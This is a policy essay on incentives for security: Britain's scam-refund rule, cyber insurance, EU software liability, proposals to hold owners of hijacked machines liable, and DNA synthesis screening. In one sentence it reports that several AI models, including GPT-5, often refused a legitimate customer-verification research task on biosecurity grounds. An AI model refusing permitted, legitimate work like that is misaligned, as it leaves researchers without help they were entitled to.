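The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no control group. Their best evidence of its effect is that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced their rate of scam money received by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest reduction was 23%. One firm that had been refunding few victims said the rule prompted a review led by its chief executive and was "the main driver behind the investment" that followed.

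The fall could have other explanations. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to move closer to the average in the next, even without a change in the law, and those with the weakest controls had the easiest improvements left to make. More firms also began checking that the name a customer entered matched the recipient's account, although the largest banks had been doing so since 2020. The rule probably caused a good part of the fall, but nobody knows how much.

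### Losses that came later or moved elsewhere

The banks' own figures seem to contradict the evaluation. Losses to APP scams rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to the trade body UK Finance (Seers, Reuters, 2026). Losses in the first half of 2026 rose 22% to £316 million (*UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, Business Quarter, 2026).

Much of the difference comes from how scams are dated. The PSR explains that UK Finance uses the date the bank closes the claim, while the evaluation uses the date the money was sent. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims in 2025 came from scams that happened before the rule. When the evaluators left out investment scams and dated the rest by claim, the two sets of figures broadly agreed.

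Delay is a weaker explanation for the rise in 2026, because a growing share of those claims must concern payments made after the rule began. It also doesn't easily explain the growth in advance-fee scams, in which criminals take deposits for things such as holiday rentals that don't exist, because victims of a fake rental find out by the time they arrive. Payment Expert (2026) reports that losses to advance-fee scams rose 65% in 2025 to £58.4 million. The evaluators also saw the number of small scams rise in the spring and summer of 2025. The 21% fall covers only one year and may not have lasted.

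Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses through international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, it would offset more than half of the £73 million reduction. After allowing for this and for scams that victims had not yet reported, the evaluators estimated that the net effect was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which are also exempt, grew from about £59 million to £153 million, though the increase began before the regulator had finished writing the rule.

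Refunds don't seem to have made customers careless. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had taken too little care, and 0.5% because they confirmed the customer was lying. The regulator's data page, PSR (2026), reports no sign that customers became significantly less cautious in the first 18 months. But a survey early in the rule's first year found that only 24% of consumers had heard of it, and people who don't know about the rule can't become less careful because of it. Carelessness could still increase as more people learn of the rule.

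The rule also leaves out companies that could stop scams earlier. Two-thirds of cases start online, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for the communications regulator to impose its strongest duties on the largest platforms. Banks would like others to share the cost, but their argument follows from the principle behind the refund rule. A social media company can remove a fake advertisement before anyone sees it, but the rule gives it no reason to do so.

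### AI on both sides of a scam

UK Finance told City AM that AI has made it easier to start committing fraud, send convincing messages in bulk, and imitate celebrities or a victim's relatives. None of these loss figures separates scams that used AI from those that didn't, so AI's share of the increase is unknown. Frontier Economics thinks AI would have increased fraud without the refund rule. If so, the rule's effect was larger than Frontier estimated, but Frontier couldn't measure AI's contribution either.

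Banks have also been buying AI. Most firms in the evaluation had improved their monitoring of payments and customers. The firm whose chief executive led a review added machine-learning models and a way to hold risky payments, and it told the evaluators that its losses were about half its forecast. PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026) reports that digital-only banks are spending far more on prevention while their losses keep rising. A growing bank can lose more money even as each customer becomes safer, so the rising losses don't prove that the spending failed.

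Business Quarter reports that losses from unauthorised fraud, in which criminals make the payment themselves, fell 2% in the first half of 2026, and the number of cases fell 17%. British banks are liable for both this and scams, so liability alone can't explain why unauthorised fraud fell while scams rose. The likely reason is that a bank can block a payment its customer never made, while a scam victim may insist on paying. Bank staff told the evaluators that they sometimes have to persuade a customer that the scammer's story is false, which they call "breaking the spell". This is harder when the scammer has used AI to imitate the voice of the customer's daughter.

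### What insurers can and can't price

Even without a refund rule, insurance could give companies a similar reason to improve their security. An insurer pays when a customer suffers a breach, so it gains by charging careful customers less. It can also learn which security products work. A single hospital learns almost nothing from a year without a breach, but an insurer might have 10,000 customers, half of them using a product that cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 2.5%. It would expect about 125 claims from those customers and 250 from the others. That difference is too large to be luck, though the insurer would have to check that careful companies weren't more likely to buy the product.

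AI could make cyber risk easier for insurers to price. With an applicant's permission, an insurer could have a model try to break into the applicant's network and set the premium according to how far it got, instead of relying on a questionnaire. Each test could cost less than an hour of a consultant's time.

In 2006, Anderson and Moore called the cyber-insurance market underdeveloped and underused, citing research that blamed this partly on correlated losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss.

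| | Clinics suffer separate attacks | One shared flaw exposes all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Typical year | About 20 claims | No claims |
| One year in 50 | About 30 claims, or $3 million | 1,000 claims, or $100 million |

An insurer with $5 million in reserve could easily survive the separate attacks, but the shared flaw would bankrupt it. To cover both, it has to keep far more in reserve and charge higher premiums, which discourage customers. Research that Anderson and Moore cite found that correlated risk leads firms to buy too little insurance and too little security. AI could make losses more correlated if many companies rely on one model, or if attackers can exploit a new flaw everywhere on the same day.

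Insurers often respond to such risks by excluding them. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, which cover harm to outsiders, so a company might still be covered under a separate cyber policy. Even when a policy applies, it may cover only part of the loss. Parametrix expected insurance to pay 10 to 20% of large American companies' direct losses from the CrowdStrike failure.

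Insurance also can't correct for losses that the policyholder never has to pay. If a hospital owes nothing to patients whose records it loses, their harm won't appear in its claims or its premium. A discount for good security will then be too small, as the discounts for LoJack were, because it will reflect only the hospital's own savings. If the hospital were liable to its patients, its premium would reflect their losses too.

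### Why software makers seldom pay

Anderson and Moore wrote that software vendors had succeeded in "dumping most software risks" on others. License terms usually disclaim responsibility for damage, and many courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses. A breach also has several causes. If a vendor left a flaw in its program, a hospital installed the patch late, and a criminal chose to attack, the vendor can blame the other two.

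Even partial liability could change what makers do. In the earlier bug-bounty example, the maker of the patient-record software would bear only $40,000 of the $2 million in damage, too little to justify a $17,000 search for the flaw. If the law made it responsible for $85,000, a little over 4% of the damage, the search would pay for itself at a 20% yearly chance of an attack.

Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law transferred software risks to vendors, because one flaw can harm so many customers at once. Under full liability, small makers might leave the market or stop selling to hospitals.

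The European Union adopted two laws in 2024 that shift part of this burden to makers.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Regulators can fine makers that break security rules | Injured people can claim compensation from makers |
| When it applies | Reporting duties from September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 | Products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 |
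| Important gaps | Medical devices, which have separate rules; volunteers' free software | Companies' own losses; purely financial losses; volunteers' free software |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours. From December 2027, makers may not release products with known exploitable flaws, and they must provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it writes. This should bring maintainers more finished patches, though it won't pay them.

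The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. License terms can't remove this liability, and the maker is still liable if a criminal exploited the flaw. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove.

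The directive would help a patient injured when an attack exploits a flaw in a hospital's software and disables a treatment machine. It does much less for a patient whose records are stolen, because it doesn't cover loss of privacy, although European data protection law may allow a separate claim. A hospital can't use the directive to recover a month's lost income. Both laws are too new for anyone to know whether they will lead makers to find and fix more flaws.

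### Charging the owners of hacked machines

Buterin would extend liability to people who neither made the software nor launched the attack. He starts with the users of AI, because they decide what it does. The usual objection is that a user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe. He replies that most of a developer's customers are neither, so developers would still have reason to build products that keep those customers from becoming liable. He accepts that someone with more money should be liable too, and considers both developers and companies that offer AI as a service for that role.

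He then suggests holding owners or operators liable if an AI takes over any of their equipment while carrying out a catastrophic attack, an option he thinks people have neglected. This would give a very wide range of organizations a reason to secure their computers and biological facilities, without giving a central authority control over AI. It would also work when nobody can identify the attacker.

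Varian had made a related proposal for the attacks of 2000, in which criminals took over thousands of computers and used them to flood websites with traffic. He observed that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but not $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon. He wanted the networks that the traffic came from to pay, since they could make their customers install protection or supply it themselves.

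Buterin's version could be very harsh on small owners. If an AI took over 10,000 machines and did $10 billion in damage, an equal share would be $1 million per machine, enough to ruin a dentist with one old server. The dentist may have installed every available patch and still lost control of the server to a zero-day. And if the attacker had a million vulnerable machines to choose from, securing the dentist's would not have reduced the damage, because the attacker could have used another machine instead.

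The threat of liability might not make small owners more careful. A dental practice worth $500,000 can't lose more than that. If the chance that an AI will use its server in a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected payment is at most $5 a year, less than the price of an hour of a technician's time. A cloud company with $100 billion in assets and a 1-in-10,000 chance would face an expected payment of up to $10 million a year. The rule would work best on large owners, so legislators could limit it to them, or exempt anyone who installs updates within a set time. For small owners, Varian's approach suggests charging the company that manages their computers.

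### When developers gain from preventing misuse

AI developers could prevent some attacks before they reach anyone's network. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models when developers profit from making their products safer. In the model, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. The developer bears no direct loss, but it can charge more for a safer product.

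Each company wants a total level of safety equal to

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is how much its accident costs depend on safety, A is how strongly its profits depend on its costs, λ is the price of safety work, and β is how quickly that work reduces accidents. If β is 1, a fourfold increase in b doubles the level the company wants.

Competition leads companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a company with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals. But when more companies compete, each has less profit at stake and wants a lower level of safety.

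The developer may invest too little because it shares the gains with its customers. Suppose an improvement costs $600,000 and is worth $100,000 to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $1 million, but a developer that can capture only half of that in higher fees won't make the improvement. With 20 customers it would. In the model, a developer that charges flat subscriptions, and whose customers also do safety work of their own, invests

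φ^(1/(1−ρ))

times the amount that would be best for the industry. Here φ is the share of the gain that it keeps, and ρ measures how well its work carries over to customers' particular uses. If both are one half, it invests a quarter of the best amount. The companies make up the difference themselves, so safety doesn't suffer in this case, but they pay more for it by each doing work that the developer could have done once.

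If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the companies that use a model to its developer, the developer raises its fees by the same amount and nobody's investment changes. Liability for harm that nobody paid for before increases investment if safety work can prevent most of that harm. Otherwise it mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall with them. Companies that use an open-weight model have to do all the safety work themselves, and they generally do less than would be done if the developer shared the work.

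Tsoy's model fits misuse badly. When a criminal uses an AI system to break into a hospital, the victim may have no connection with the developer or its customers. In that case, b is zero in Tsoy's formula, and so is the level of safety that customers will pay for. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main analysis leaves out direct harm to consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for safeguards against hacking, so they must have other reasons, such as their reputations, the threat of regulation or their own principles. Those reasons may weaken if a competitor gains customers by refusing fewer requests. A fine for failing to take reasonable precautions would make b positive, but it would be hard to collect from a developer that has released its model's weights and can no longer see who uses them.

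### What competition did before the law changed

Before Britain required refunds, it tried two weaker remedies that relied more on firms' own choices. The first was a voluntary code for refunding scam victims. By 2022, it covered about 90% of relevant payments, which shows that large banks will accept some responsibility without a law. But firms that didn't join refunded only 17% of losses in 2023, compared with 68% for members. Average losses were also almost four times as high on payments outside the code.

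As a second remedy, the regulator began publishing in October 2023 how much fraud the largest banking groups suffered and how many victims they refunded. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the worst banks lost business as a result, as they should have if customers punish poor security once they can see it. Banks mostly used the figures to compare themselves with one another. A customer has little reason to change banks over a risk of losing less than £200 per £1 million sent, even though those losses add up to hundreds of millions of pounds.

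Requiring refunds seems to have worked better than publishing results, and it worked partly through competition. Banks chose their own methods, many bought tools from specialist companies, and the evaluators think the rule strengthened the business case for such tools. This supports the moderate version of the market argument, in which companies compete under rules that make them pay for harm they could have prevented, over the view that competition needs no help.

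Applying the same approach to stolen medical records would be harder. A legislature could set a payment of, say, $50 per record, so that patients wouldn't have to prove their losses. A clinic that lost 100,000 records would owe $5 million, which few clinics have. The law would also have to require insurance, and insurers would have to be willing to cover a flaw that exposed every clinic using the same software.

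## A hard case: defense against biological attack

Premise 6, that losses correct the market in time, is much more plausible for fraud than for biological attacks. British banks could lose money to scammers one year and spend more on prevention the next, but a deliberately caused epidemic might kill millions before anyone could adjust.

### Few attacks and few customers

Computer security companies learn from constant attacks. But biological attacks are so rare that companies selling protection against them have almost no failures to study, and buyers have almost no evidence of whether the protection works.

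Repair is also much slower than in software. A software maker can often write a patch in two weeks and offer it to every customer at once. Vaccine makers have to design a product, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to patients one at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was unusually fast for a vaccine.

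A hospital pays for network monitoring every month because criminals try to break in every month. A vaccine against a disease that may never appear has no regular customers. Suppose a company could develop one for $500 million, and there is a 2% chance that anyone will need it before the patent expires. If the company would earn $5 billion in that case, its expected revenue is $100 million, so it won't develop the vaccine. Yet if the vaccine would prevent $1 trillion in losses, its expected value to society is $20 billion.

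Much of that value would go to people who never bought the vaccine, because each vaccinated person is less likely to infect others. As with LoJack, buyers would pay for their own protection and ignore most of the benefit to everyone else.

### More damage than any firm can pay

Liability can make a company account for harm to outsiders, but only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. Society's expected loss is $10 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is at most $10,000 a year.

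If a safety measure cost $100,000 a year and halved the danger, it would save society $5 million a year and the company $5,000. A company interested only in profit wouldn't pay for it. Larger court awards wouldn't change that decision, because $100 million would already bankrupt the company.

Compulsory insurance would help a little. If the law required $1 billion of cover, the premium would be at least $100,000 a year. Halving the danger might reduce that by $50,000, which is half the cost of the safety measure. Cover for the full $100 billion would cost at least $10 million a year, a tenth of everything the company owns, and it is hard to imagine an insurer that could pay the claim.

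Experience wouldn't correct the problem either. If 100 companies each ran this risk independently, about 90% of decades would pass without a disaster. Companies that skipped the safety measure would usually look as safe as the others and have lower costs, so competition would favor them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The trade in synthetic DNA already has this problem. Researchers send a genetic sequence to a company, called a provider, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. They use it to develop vaccines, medical tests and much else. A few sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so many providers screen orders. They compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and if it matches one, they check the customer's identity and reason for ordering.

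The checks are cheap for most orders. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of about £0.10 per gene-length order for checking the sequence and £0.95 for checking the customer. The customer figure is an average over all orders, and checking a customer whose sequence raises a concern costs about £73.

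Providers may lose more from the delay that screening causes than from the checks. Some customers prefer quick delivery with few questions, so a provider that screens can lose business to one that doesn't (Beal and Alexanian, 2025, *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*). Honest customers have no selfish reason to pay extra for screening, since it protects them no more than it protects anyone else.

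Providers also have to make difficult judgments about which sequences are dangerous. Members of an industry working group agreed on whether 76.4% of a set of sequences were harmless or potentially dangerous, disagreed about 5.1%, and considered the rest too poorly studied to classify. A provider that refuses orders for doubtful sequences loses legitimate customers, but filling them risks a penalty if the government later takes a stricter view. Beal and Alexanian are helping to develop a standard that lists the disputed sequences openly, so that regulators can enforce the rules where experts agree.

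AI could reduce the cost of screening customers. Acelas and colleagues tested five models on checking customers' employers, email addresses, past research and possible sanctions. The best model made the right decision 90.2% of the time on 41 customer profiles, compared with 89.0% for human experts. It cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, including a person's time to review the results and decide what to do with the order.

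The test was small. Two of the study's authors served as the human experts, and one of them builds screening software for a living. The cost figures leave out any later correspondence with the customer. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, often refused the task on biosecurity grounds, so the researchers had to exclude them.

Cheaper screening makes it easier for conscientious providers to compete. But even at $1.18, screening costs more than not screening, so careless providers have little reason to start.

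### What voluntary screening has achieved

The gene synthesis industry began screening though no general law required it. Many of its leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common procedure for checking sequences and customers. The companies acted partly out of concern about misuse and partly, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, to make sure any government rules would be well reasoned.

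*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major providers commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. China has no national guidance on screening, yet its large providers BGI and Tsingke Biotech take part in the consortium. This is a real achievement for voluntary action, since each company accepted costs it could have avoided.

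It is harder to say how well the screening works. Beal and Alexanian note that there was no agreed way to verify a provider's claims. They count 19 organizations that publicly attested to following the US government's 2024 framework, but that figure doesn't measure how many passed a test of their screening.

If buyers know which provider doesn't screen, the other providers' precautions do little to stop someone with bad intentions. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, sets goals for 2030 that are meant to address this. It calls for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and for policies that leave enough uncertainty that nobody can easily identify the providers that might let a dangerous order through.

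Uncertainty about which providers screen orders would deter attackers much as LoJack's hidden transmitters deter car thieves. If 80% of providers screened and 90% of those recognized a dangerous sequence, a buyer who had to choose a provider at random would face a 72% chance of detection. But secrecy would also weaken the commercial incentive to screen, because honest customers can't reward careful providers they can't identify. A government list of approved providers would help those customers, though attackers could infer that providers missing from the list may not be screening.

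### What the law requires

Export controls in more than 50 countries already make some screening necessary for shipments abroad. General rules on screening are weaker:

| | Main rule as of early December 2026 | Who has to follow it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on November 5, 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Laboratories with federal life-science funding, which must buy from approved suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion from it |
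| Britain | Guidance issued in October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Proposal published in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of yearly worldwide revenue |

The American policy replaces suppliers' own assurances with testing. To be approved, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through a screening system that the US standards agency has verified. It must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, which would otherwise let buyers avoid suppliers. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

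Privately funded buyers are exempt from the U.S. DNA screening policy. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that a supplier with only private customers therefore has little reason to pay for screening. It adds that a future administration could revise the policy. The gap is large, since an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

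Congress could close this gap by passing the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in January that would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the Senate bill with a similar House bill and pass it. European health ministers first debated the EU proposal in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

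Large providers may support a mandate partly because it would raise their smaller rivals' costs. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench the biggest companies. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that this worry is largely unpersuasive, because many firms compete in the market, cheap screening tools exist, and regulators can adapt the requirements to different kinds of business. The low cost per order supports AEI's argument, although a small provider also has to pay to set up the system and keep records.

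A fine for failing to screen can work where liability for a catastrophe can't, because the fine doesn't depend on a catastrophe happening. Suppose the company with $100 million in assets has yearly revenue of $50 million and would have to spend $100,000 a year on screening. Under the EU proposal, its maximum fine would be $2.5 million. If it didn't screen and inspectors had a 10% chance of catching it each year, its expected fine could reach $250,000 a year, and screening would cost less. Competitors that already screen would also stop losing business to it on price.

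Fines can enforce only what inspectors know how to test. Mehta and Hopkins warn that lists of dangerous sequences may go out of date quickly as AI designs new ones. A provider could then follow every rule and still miss a dangerous order.

### How supporters of wide access treat biology

Zuckerberg, who argues that everyone should have superintelligence, is more cautious about biology than about computer security. In Meta's essay, he calls for "additional humility" because few precedents show how likely biological or chemical harm is. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused significant problems, perhaps because such attacks offer less financial reward than cyberattacks. He thinks AI developers should keep reducing these risks in their models, and that society should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear.

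His point about money is reasonable. Ransomware gangs attack hospitals because hospitals pay, and nobody has a comparable way to profit from epidemics. If biological attacks have been rare for lack of motive, better AI may not change that much, but if they have been rare because they are difficult, it could change that a great deal. The decades of safety before capable AI are consistent with both explanations.

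Waiting for harmful examples is a more serious weakness, because it relies on premise 6. A small failed attack might give governments the warning they need, but if the first clear example is a major epidemic, the change of strategy will come too late for its victims.

Zuckerberg proposes that, before an attack, governments limit the production and distribution of dangerous physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and speed up the approval of new treatments. DNA screening fits the first proposal well. Competition alone would not produce either measure.

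Kapoor and Narayanan also favor controls on physical materials. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that AI may make some information easier to get, but an attacker would still need supplies, equipment and practical skill. They recommend better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests by trusted experts to find gaps in these controls. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

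Mehta and Hopkins call DNA synthesis the key chokepoint for preventing misuse, but they object to restricting AI models because that relies on a single chokepoint. Screening DNA orders could have the same weakness if governments relied on nothing else. DNA synthesis is still a more promising chokepoint than model access, because providers can refuse to ship DNA, while nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory will make screening less effective if they spread without controls.

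Buterin puts more emphasis on limiting an epidemic after it starts. He imagines a city in 2042 where filters clean the indoor air, pocket devices detect a new virus, and medical facilities can make a vaccine within weeks from free instructions. In this scenario, a disease that might once have been five times worse than Covid disappears in two months.

Measures that each prevent only some infections can together stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If cleaner air prevents 40% of those infections, the number falls to 1.5. If masks and staying home prevent 40% of the rest, the number falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks.

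Clean air avoids some of the market problems that vaccines have, because it also protects people from ordinary colds and flu. Suppose filters for an office cost $10,000 a year, save the employer $8,000 in sick leave and save other people $6,000. The employer won't buy them without a subsidy of a little over $2,000. The employer could also see within a few winters whether sick leave had fallen, without waiting for an attack.

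Open-source vaccines have no such everyday use. Buterin hopes that publishing their designs will earn public trust. But without the public-goods funding he favors, a company that publishes its design will struggle to recover the cost of testing it. He notes that the leading vaccine projects are still proprietary.

### Paying for defense in advance

A government can become the missing customer by promising to buy a product before anyone has developed it. In the earlier example, a company could expect only $100 million in revenue from a vaccine that would cost $500 million. If a government promised $700 million for a stockpile, whether or not an attack came, the company could profit from developing it. The public would pay far less than the vaccine's expected value of $20 billion, and several companies could compete to supply it.

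The best-known such promise was for an ordinary disease. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy vaccines for low-income countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of child deaths. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that companies had developed three vaccines under the scheme. More than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

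This is good evidence that public money can draw private companies into a market they would otherwise neglect. It is weaker evidence that a promise of money can get companies to develop a new technology, because they were already developing pneumococcal vaccines for rich countries when the donors made their commitment. The commitment probably did more to expand production than to start new research.

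Biological defense is also harder to specify in a contract. Donors knew which disease they wanted to prevent, and babies in poor countries would need the vaccine every year. A government preparing for an attack doesn't know which disease to expect, so it may do better to pay companies to keep factories ready that can switch quickly between vaccines. It would have to pay them even in years without an emergency, and test the factories with regular drills, because a company could otherwise collect the money without being ready.

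The American screening policy uses public purchasing differently, by limiting which suppliers federally funded laboratories may use. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They think US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign providers would have to screen to sell to American buyers. The estimate of half assumes rules covering the whole American market, but the November policy covers only buyers with federal money.
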